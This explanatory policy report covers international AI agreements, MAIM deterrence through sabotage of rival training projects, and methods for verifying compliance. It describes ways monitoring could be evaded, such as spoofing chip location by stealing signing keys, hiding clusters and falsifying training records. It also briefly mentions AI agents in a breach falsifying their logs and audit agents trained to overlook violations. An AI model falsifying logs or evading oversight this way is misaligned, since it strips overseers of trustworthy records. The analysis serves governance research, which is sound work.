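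The partnership's members would contribute money, computers, data or staff to a few central laboratories. These would look for cheaper methods rather than try to match American spending, and would concentrate on reliable models for uses such as government services. Abecassis and colleagues think that even a project slightly behind the frontier would reduce members' dependence and give them more influence in negotiations. By competing for researchers, it might also push private companies to behave more responsibly.

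A sceptic could answer that members should simply download an open model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose test results approached those of the best closed American models, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*. Abecassis and colleagues accept that such models are good enough for many businesses, but they worry that governments will stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous, which would leave countries without their own laboratories further behind.

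### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project that would include the United States from the start. It would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, an organisation that Western governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

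The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. China could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, despite its role in making chips. Shares in the project would determine votes:

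| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors | 23% |

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision.

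Forethought's draft treaty, attached to the proposal, is looser and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so the United States could end up able to make these decisions alone if only voting shares counted. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent set aside for later investors, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would amount to 67.5 per cent of the votes (52 ÷ 77).

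MacAskill adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down. Engineers would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. He concedes that the United States might reject the shutdown switches.

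Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Non-members that also stopped such training would be in good standing and would receive shares, cheap access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

This design would restrain American companies directly, which a coalition of bridge powers could not do. But it would not slow the technology at first, because the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill would accept earlier AGI in return for a lead big enough to let the project pause at dangerous moments. Someone who thinks developers cannot yet control such systems would reject that bargain. MacAskill has become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are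 more likely to lead companies to solve alignment.

### China's organisation

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twelve are in Asia, ten in Africa, four in Latin America and three in Europe, according to HK01's *29國 vs 35國*. The signatories include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Nine more countries had joined by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

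WAICO is aimed mainly at countries that want to use AI but cannot afford to build much of it. China has promised 5,000 training and research places for developing countries over five years, along with regional cooperation centres. Any sovereign state may join, whatever its political system. This has obvious appeal for countries outside the main existing initiatives. Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* cites a 2024 finding by a United Nations advisory body that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

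When WAICO was founded, it had no budget mechanism or binding standards, and some members' parliaments had not yet approved their participation. For now, its influence comes from making Chinese models and training attractive. Countries that build public services on Chinese AI may later find it convenient to adopt Chinese standards. Because WAICO includes one of the two leading AI powers, it could in principle restrain some frontier developers, but its members have not agreed to any requirements for Chinese companies.

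### When coalitions become blocs

Coalitions of willing states can divide the world as well as unite parts of it. Brookings said the 2026 AI summits revealed a widening divide between the United States and China. One of Washington's own groupings, Pax Silica, has grown from 7 signatories to 24 since the State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Another, a 35-country statement, promotes AI investment. AI Central reported that, as of August, only Kazakhstan had joined both the American and Chinese efforts.

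The State Department then drafted a letter warning countries that signing up to China's framework would exclude them from the American coalition, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026). If the United States enforced that rule, a country could no longer join one group for chips and the other for training.

This would complicate Burnham's plan. According to HK01's lists, ten of the G20's 19 countries had signed the American investment statement and five had helped found WAICO. Britain is among the ten, so Chinese officials may question its neutrality as a broker.

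A complete split is still unlikely. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can fence off hardware but that software will keep crossing between the blocs. American companies' use of Chinese models is some evidence for this. On OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models, Chinese models' share of American firms' usage rose from about 11 per cent before February 2026 to more than 30 per cent, according to AI Central. Countries can also belong to groups with different purposes. Kenya, for example, helped to found WAICO and belongs, with the United States, to the international network of AI institutes.

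### Chips, markets and bargaining power

The main objection is that a coalition cannot restrain developers in countries that stay outside it. Supporters reply that the leading powers need things other countries control.

Forethought suggests, for example, that countries supplying chip-making equipment could refuse to sell it to the United States, or threaten to sell it to China. The Dutch company ASML gives the Netherlands some leverage, and The National reported Dutch opposition to a proposed American measure to limit China's access to chips. But existing data centres would keep running without new equipment, and the United States could retaliate by withholding its own chips. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union have also joined Pax Silica, so a boycott would go against an arrangement they accepted in June.

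MacAskill replies that these threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up little by joining his project. That answer depends on the United States keeping control of most decisions, and it would be much less convincing if the coalition wanted American companies to stop training models.

Certified countries could use access to their markets to achieve aims more modest than a halt in development. Suppose an American developer earns $100 billion a year, $25 billion of it from those countries. If meeting their testing and reporting rules cost $5 billion, the developer would do better to comply than to lose that revenue. But if the rules required a halt that would cost it $60 billion because a rival carried on, leaving those markets would lose it less money.

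Certification would also be harder to use against the United States than against a small country. Failing to certify the United States would exclude every American developer, including careful ones, and certified countries would lose access to some of the best models. They would impose on themselves the weakness that Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid. A ban on only individual unsafe models would be a smaller threat, but members would be more willing to carry it out.

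Supporters of a shared laboratory reply mainly that it would give its members bargaining power. A country with its own capable model has more to offer in negotiations and less to fear from losing access to American models. But building that model means entering the race. One commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* argued that a joint project could reduce the number of competitors, because members would have less reason to develop frontier AI separately. That might be true of a project that included the United States. But the Oxford plan rests on the claim that no bridge power could stay at the frontier alone, so its laboratory would replace few serious national projects and would probably add a competitor.

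The members could limit that harm by promising to stop their largest training runs whenever the United States and China verifiably stopped theirs. Forethought raises a similar possibility, in which democratic countries buy large numbers of chips and say they will use them only in an international project. Such a promise would give the coalition something to trade, but the coalition would first have to spend billions of dollars on chips it might never use.

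## The case against any agreement

The best argument against every agreement described so far starts from the premise that AI is dangerous. If someone will soon build an extremely powerful system, it matters a great deal who builds it first, and an agreement could let a worse government get there first.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) carefully reconstructs this view but rejects it. Supporters of racing assume developers could soon build AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. They also assume that sole control of AGI would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. A nation's security would then depend on who built AGI first, and supporters think some rival is already racing or soon will be. Anyone who accepts these assumptions will see even a short delay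 as a threat.

A lead also gives a developer time to be careful. Suppose an American laboratory is 12 months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor. It can spend most of a year testing a dangerous system and still finish first. If both countries agree to stop for six months and the Chinese laboratory secretly carries on, the lead shrinks to six months, and so does the time available for testing. Opponents of an agreement add that stopping might do little for safety anyway, because researchers learn to control advanced systems partly by studying them, and may soon be able to use those systems to help with the research.

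But a lead makes people safer only if the leader eventually uses some of it to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a racing country would instead give up some safety to stay ahead, which would make several catastrophes more likely, including an AI takeover and a preventive war. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is, and point out that one country's conduct affects the other's. When they wrote in July 2025, they did not think a race had begun. Bessent's later insistence on keeping the American lead makes that harder to believe, but it doesn't show that Beijing would race whatever Washington did.

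### Cheating and open societies

The history of biological weapons supports the fear that rivals will cheat. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after scientists defected.

Opponents also argue that an agreement restrains an open society more than a closed one, because its journalists, courts and whistleblowers expose violations. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state does better to restrain itself when the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty is greater than 1 point. Suppose the penalty is 2 points, and the chance of exposure is 80 per cent in the United States but 30 per cent in China. The expected penalty is then 1.6 points for the United States and 0.6 for China, so the same agreement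 restrains only the United States.

This is a strong argument against limits that nobody checks, but a weaker one against verified limits, because inspections would raise the lower figure. Chinese officials could make the same complaint about the United States, which can hide work in classified programmes and where a new president can abandon a predecessor's promise.

The remaining objection is that an international body would stifle a technology that mostly does good. The public blames officials for accidents but rarely for medicines that nobody invented, so a regulator has reason to be too cautious. The vetoes in the MIRI treaty could make such caution permanent.

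### What Washington opposes

Trump made this last objection in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", which people had to manage very carefully. He said he did not want to do anything that could destroy its potential, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

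His administration accepts some regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told G7 ministers in December 2025 that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver AI's full benefits, according to Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*. He wanted each country to write its own rules for particular sectors.

The United States took this position to the G20 in September 2026, where it planned to ask members not to create AI oversight bodies. Stan called the argument procedural because the United States was trying to block bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred.

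The ministers adopted a milder text. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. The ministers aimed to reserve new regulation for problems that existing law cannot handle, and to consider what people lose when a technology is delayed. Their longer G20 statement repeats the wording on sovereignty. In neither text did they tell governments not to set up oversight bodies, so the United States got the general principle it wanted but not, at least in writing, the specific restriction. Burnham could promote his Manchester Compact without contradicting either document.

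Commercial rivalry probably explains part of the American position. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said the growing use of Chinese models made it more urgent for the administration to keep other countries using American technology, according to Mint's *AI rules vs innovation*. A global regulator could hinder that aim even if its rules made AI safer.

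### Why Washington still talks to Beijing

The United States does sign AI agreements when they protect its lead. On 15 November, four days before Trump's speech, it joined nine partners in a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology.

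The talks with China fit the same policy for a different reason. Exchanging warnings and test methods does not limit what an American company may build or give a foreign official authority over it, and a war started by mistake would hurt the leader as much as its rival. The arguments about leads, cheating and stifled innovation are therefore strong against a cap on training but weak against an incident channel. An opponent who also rejects the channel has to argue that it would create false confidence or lead to a larger agreement.

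Trump's words rule out more cooperation than his policy does. An objection to "globalist" rules could still allow a deal between two governments, but an objection to "anything to control" AI would seem to cover the joint guardrails he announced the next day. The contradiction will matter only if those guardrails restrict companies. So far the cooperation has been slight. In mid-November the two governments had not yet put their emergency mechanism into operation and were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported.

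### Sabotage in place of a treaty

The national-lead argument has a problem, because a lead big enough to guarantee American safety would leave China at America's mercy, and China might attack before the United States got that far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

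"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a hands-off policy as incoherent. It predicts that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. It also argues that an American crash programme to monopolise superintelligence would provoke China to attack the programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to rely on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, no state makes an all-out bid for dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply,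 and as a last resort fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, and that MAIM needs no "lengthy treaty negotiations", only a shared recognition of the situation.

The more power a government expects from superintelligence, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose a government gains 10 points if it wins and loses 5 if rivals disable its project. If *s* is the chance that rivals disable the project in time, the expected value of trying is 10(1 − *s*) − 5*s*, or 10 − 15*s*, so the government holds back only if *s* is above two-thirds. If winning is worth 100 points, *s* has to be above 95 per cent. A government that fears losing control of its own system is easier to deter, though.

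For sabotage to succeed, the rivals have to see the project, recognise it as a bid for dominance while there is still time, and disable it. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, *s* is about 73 per cent. That is enough when winning is worth 10 points, but if it is worth 100, each step needs a chance of about 98 per cent.

### Seeing the project

Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that a hidden flaw in a phone or in workplace messaging software would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that satellites can easily find a huge data centre. They even advise against trying to secure laboratories against the most capable foreign intelligence services, because it would take years and slow the work.

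This is plausible for a project that needs thousands of people and a new power station. It is less plausible if AI systems do most of the research and run on chips that also serve ordinary customers, because the project would leave fewer of the traces that spies usually look for. Better algorithms would reduce those traces further by letting developers use smaller clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want inspections so that states do not have to rely on espionage alone, and suggest that AI inspectors could report whether a facility was building a dangerous model without revealing its code.

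### Knowing when to act

Nuclear deterrence usually threatens retaliation for an unmistakable event, such as a missile strike. MAIM requires a government to attack before any harm has happened, based on its own judgement of where a research project is heading. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. They distinguish this from research in which AI merely assists people, but a foreign government may struggle to tell how much the people in a laboratory still contribute.

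People may recognise the decisive moment only after it has passed, which gives a frightened government a reason to strike early. Suppose Beijing sees a 10 per cent chance that an American project will gain a decisive advantage this year. China would lose 100 points if that happened and 5 points if it attacked the project. If Beijing could tell when the project was about to succeed, it could wait, and would attack in only one case out of ten. If it can't, waiting has an expected loss of 10 points, so it does better to attack every time. Washington can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to hide the project or hurry to finish it.

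Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the main dangers of racing. They think such a war is especially plausible if a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A clear threshold would reduce mistakes about timing, but it would not make that promise credible.

### Retaliation that stays limited

The threat also has to be believable without risking a general war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers protect their projects well enough against subtler sabotage, rivals will have only missile threats left, which would be dangerously unstable. A government might doubt that China would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and continue its project. If China then did it, both sides would have to stop the fighting from spreading.

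Hendrycks and colleagues reply that missiles are probably unnecessary. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. They want governments to prepare more cyberattacks, and to build data centres far from cities in case someone does fire a missile.

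Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but the quietest ones are a poor deterrent. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which helps a saboteur avoid blame, but the victim may then blame bad luck and start again. An attack that the victim recognises is a better deterrent but invites retaliation. A state that expects sabotage could also easily mistake an accident like the Hugging Face breach for the first attack, so MAIM would make an incident channel more necessary.

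### The agreement inside deterrence

The basic threat needs no agreement. A government can spy, prepare its attacks and announce what it would not tolerate, whether or not its rival consents. But much of what would make the threat stable requires the rival's cooperation:

| Condition | What a state can do alone | What it needs from its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Spy on the rival's projects | Access for inspectors |
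| A recognisable threshold | Announce which projects it would attack | The same understanding of the threshold |
| Credible retaliation | Prepare cyberattacks | Data centres that remain vulnerable |
| Limited retaliation | Build its own data centres away from cities | Recognition that an attack has a limited aim |

Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of this. They want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. They also recommend "formal understandings" against fortifying data centres. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They add that states could share off-switches for dangerous projects.

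Deterrence can therefore begin without an agreement, but the stable version in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes one. At a minimum, the two governments would need a shared understanding of which projects justify sabotage, a way to explain an attack or accident quickly, and a promise not to put their laboratories beyond the reach of sabotage. They could settle these terms through public statements and private talks instead of a treaty. The promise would still be hard to defend, because an American president would have to tell voters that the country's most valuable laboratories were deliberately left vulnerable to Chinese sabotage. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years.

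A more ambitious plan, multi-sovereign deterrence, would build the threat of sabotage into an international organisation. The organisation would gather most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities, set adjustable limits on what anyone could develop there, and be able to stop dangerous work by cutting off access to the chips. Member states would have their own ways to monitor and stop it, from collective off-switches to intervention by a single country in an extreme case. This would make it harder for the organisation or any one member to use the system to dominate the rest.

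That would be a much larger agreement than any warning channel, and Trump's objection to globalist regulation would fully apply to it. Giving more states the power to intervene also raises the chance of a mistake. If ten states could each halt the work alone, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of halting it on a false alarm, the chance of at least one wrongful halt would be about 18 per cent a year. Requiring several states to act together would reduce that risk, but would also let a group of friendly states protect a project that frightened everyone else.

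The plan's way of recruiting members has another weakness. Countries such as France and Britain would form an open coalition and announce deliberately ambiguous thresholds for intervention in advance, to persuade reluctant powers that racing was futile. The ambiguity may stop a developer from working right up to the threshold, but it also leaves every government guessing when an attack will come, and that uncertainty encourages a first strike.

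## Can compliance be checked?

An agreement needs enough checking that a government would expect to lose by cheating. Let *G* be what a government gains if it cheats and nobody notices, *L* what it loses if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they catch it in time. If complying is worth zero, cheating has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

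With *G* = 3 and *L* = 1, the chance of detection must be above 75 per cent. If *L* rises to 6, it only has to be above 33 per cent. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak checks, but only while the prize is modest. As with the threat of sabotage, only near-certain detection would deter a government that expected superintelligence to bring it dominance.

Detection is "in time" if it comes before the cheat has secured its gain. Western governments learned of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme only after it had run for well over a decade. An AI violation could be over much sooner. By MIRI's figures, a data centre with 100,000 chips would exceed the draft treaty's cap in about three hours. An inspector who came monthly might find a finished model that had already been copied elsewhere.

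The formula leaves out the harm of a false accusation, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It also treats *L* as certain, although the other government may overlook a violation rather than lose the agreement. Finally, it covers only governments that cheat deliberately for gain, but a government may also cheat out of fear if it believes its rival is already cheating, and a company may break the rules without its government knowing.

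A cheat will also choose the route with the lowest *p*. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 40 per cent in hidden ones, *p* is about 40 per cent. Using several methods on the same weak point can raise *p*. Three independent methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation have an 87.5 per cent chance together. But methods are often not independent. For example, a small and loyal team would defeat both interviews and whistleblower schemes.

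### Finding data centres from outside

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites because it has to get rid of so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller facilities can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses, although even 100 chips could pass MIRI's cap in about four months:

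| H100s | Power | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, because a data centre's demand is high and barely changes between day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW. If a screening program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 20,000 of them, inspectors would have 200 false alarms to investigate.

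Satellite imagery and electricity records are both available today and expose few secrets, since neither shows what the chips are doing. Satellites work without the other state's permission, but electricity records usually require its cooperation, and it could falsify them. A state could also hide chips underground or inside a factory, although that would involve more contractors who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that deliberately hid its chips could conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Their 10,000-chip limit for satellites rests on a single public study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

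### Tracking chips

Governments could look for smaller clusters by tracking chips instead of buildings. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, so inspectors could count production there as well as at TSMC's factories. A registry would record each new chip as it left the factory, then track its owner and location until it was destroyed. Inspectors could count the chips at a random sample of sites and install cameras to check that none were removed.

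Chips could also reveal their location by replying to a signal from a server, which times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, and servers in other places can narrow the area. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that the method fails if someone extracts the secret key with which the chip signs its replies, because another machine in the right place could then impersonate the chip.

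Inspectors could start counting declared chips as soon as governments let them in, but location reporting probably needs more secure chips than those now in use. A registry would reveal where data centres are, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

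The chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. A registry could stop that number from growing, but it would not locate the missing chips.

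### Recording and limiting what chips do

A chip's location does not show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Security features inside the chip are one way to find out. Confidential computing, which some AI chips already offer, encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and signs a statement of which program ran. A chip could use it to certify which code and data produced a model without revealing either.

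Companies designed these features to protect customers from hackers and cloud providers. Under a treaty, the likely attacker would be a government with physical possession of the chips and years to work on them. The features have a poor record even against much weaker attackers. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security chip in 2020. A flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes confidential computing on AI chips as needing more research before governments could rely on it.

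Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because both governments can inspect them and engineers can attach them to existing chips. A network tap records data passing between machines, while a sensor measures something physical such as power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current feeding an Nvidia H200, including while it was secretly training a model and supposedly serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes placing taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Those taps would make it harder to get the results of secret training out, though they would not directly stop the training.

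Devices can also limit what chips do. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but slow connections to everything else. A slow connection would still carry a model's written answers, which take up a few kilobytes each. It would obstruct training a model with 100 billion weights across many groups, because the groups might have to exchange 200-gigabyte updates repeatedly. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this limit. By MIRI's figures, a single group of 128 chips could also pass the draft treaty's cap in about three months but would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the method suits a higher cap better.

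Any device inside a rival's data centre could be used for spying or sabotage. Both sides would want to agree on its design, take random samples apart and restrict what it could transmit. A device that switched off unlicensed chips would be even more sensitive, because whoever controlled the licences could shut down the other country's data centres.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that developers could build and install some separate devices after several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one promising kind in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is already testing network taps on a rack of H200s. It also reports that the start-up Lucid Computing has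 built a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes both its failures and its successes. Both firms build this technology, so that team's results will be better evidence than the firms' own optimistic assessments.

### Re-running training records

Inspectors could check a developer's account of its training without reading its code. The method has four steps:

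1. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model, along with the code and data. It gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each record, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
2. Inspectors later choose some stretches of the training at random.
3. A neutral data centre, which both governments have inspected and guard together, repeats those stretches from one snapshot to the next.
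4. The data centre reports only whether the results match and whether the training followed the rules.

Inspectors can detect large-scale falsification by checking a fairly small sample of the records. If 5 per cent of the recorded stretches are false and inspectors repeat a sample of 50, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch. But a developer might construct false records that still pass, a problem that Baker and colleagues say researchers have not yet fully solved.

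The developer could also report some of its training accurately and omit the rest. To catch that, inspectors would use power readings and similar measurements to estimate how much computing the chips could have done, then compare that total with the records. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 5 per cent margin of error in those measurements could hide the work of 500 chips. An imprecise check may be good enough for a high limit but nearly useless for a low one. On MIRI's figures, those 500 chips would need more than six years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but would pass the draft treaty's cap in a little over three weeks.

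This method would reveal almost nothing beyond a pass or fail result if it worked perfectly. It does not yet exist at the scale a treaty would need, and nobody has built the neutral data centre.

### Asking the people involved

Training a frontier model takes a lot of people, and any of them could report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. As AI systems take over more of the research, violators will need fewer people and will be able to choose the most loyal.

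Governments have experience running whistleblower schemes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum could matter a great deal to a Chinese engineer, but the Chinese government might see the offer as an invitation to defect. Inspectors could also meet every employee regularly, so that a whistleblower would not stand out by asking for a meeting.

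Interviews can expose people who don't confess if their accounts conflict. Scher and colleagues would interview researchers as well as cooling technicians and hardware suppliers, who might know about an undeclared building. Interviewers can protect trade secrets by keeping to a list of agreed questions. Interviews can be used today, but nobody knows how well they would work in a state that watches its employees closely. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

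### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments do not have to wait for secure devices. Under their proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine hardware and read the companies' messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, suggested the idea.

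This would let inspectors enforce rules whose violations a power meter cannot detect. They could check whether the jobs using the most computation involved an AI system running its own research. They could also compare a model's abilities before and after further training, or enforce limits on how long AI agents work without supervision. Companies already keep most of the necessary records, so Choussat and Khoja think that providing access could be almost as simple as giving inspectors permission to read them.

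But the inspectors would depend heavily on those records, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their logs. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a company's own AI agents could search its files for violations, but a company that wanted to cheat could train those agents to miss them. AI reviewers that both governments trusted would be safer, though developing them would require more research.

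The proposal accepts a large loss of secrecy. Choussat and Khoja argue that AI companies leak so much, and are so easy for a state to spy on, that official access would change little. This probably understates the difference. A spy gets only some of the information and may misunderstand it, while an inspector could read everything and ask the engineers to explain. The leading laboratory also has more to lose. A rival could not use what it learned to train a better model during a slowdown, but it would keep that knowledge if the agreement collapsed.

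Other researchers put more weight on secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will use AI for intelligence and military work, and that a treaty might have to cover even those uses. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They consider checks that rely on people a useful addition, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone. Baker and colleagues also want much more research and testing before states trust the devices, although they think whistleblower schemes and interviews could offer some assurance sooner.

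The two sides agree on more of the engineering than this suggests. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart had already concluded that most methods needed years of development, but that physical access could often replace them. The two sides differ mainly in how much political will they expect. Choussat and Khoja imagine a shock, such as mass unemployment or a terrorist attack using AI, that frightens both governments into opening their laboratories. Advocates of secure devices want an agreement that less frightened governments could accept. A device that protects secrets might also make leaders more willing to agree, because they would have less to give up.

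Inspecting known laboratories would not reveal a secret one. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' sales records with declared data centres, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This would probably catch a very large project. It is less likely to find a few thousand chips among the million or so that nobody has traced, so their claim of "high confidence" is stronger than the evidence supports.

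Governments could combine the two approaches by sending inspectors first and installing devices as they became reliable. But they would need to fund the devices before the emergency that made inspections acceptable, since even the quickest to build and install would take months.

### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Rivals have let in each other's inspectors before. American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, and Choussat and Khoja argue that counting warheads is harder to accept than checking work logs. But a count reveals little about how to build a warhead, and the New START treaty of 2010 let the host cover the warheads before inspectors looked. An inspector who reads an AI company's code, however, could learn how to build its systems.

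The United States has also kept full-time inspectors from its nuclear regulator at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. This shows that an industry can work under daily observation, but those inspectors answer to the plants' own government.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals, cameras and measurements of nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. It also examines buildings during construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room or pipe, and inspectors could do the same at data centres. The IAEA failed badly in Iraq, which ran a secret enrichment programme during the 1980s while the agency inspected declared sites, and inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. The agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so an AI inspectorate would probably depend on them too.

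The Chemical Weapons Convention faces a problem closer to AI's, because ordinary factories use many of the same chemicals as weapons makers. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. It may still have deterred some violations, but it does little to deter a government that expects nobody to use it.

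AI chips are easier to track than nuclear material in one respect, because no country can mine them, but they are harder to track in most others. The IAEA has long treated about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and the physics behind that figure does not change. The computation needed for a given AI system falls every year, so inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters. The theft of a model is also harder to detect than the theft of plutonium, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place.

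### Matching methods to agreements

| Agreement | What others need to know | Most useful methods | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Whether a government reported what it knew | Victims' network records, whistleblowers | Mostly, except for accidents that stay inside a laboratory |
| Bans on use | Who or what made a decision | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Weakly |
| Bans on capability | What a model can do, and whether the tested model is the one in use | Outside testing, confidential computing | Partly |
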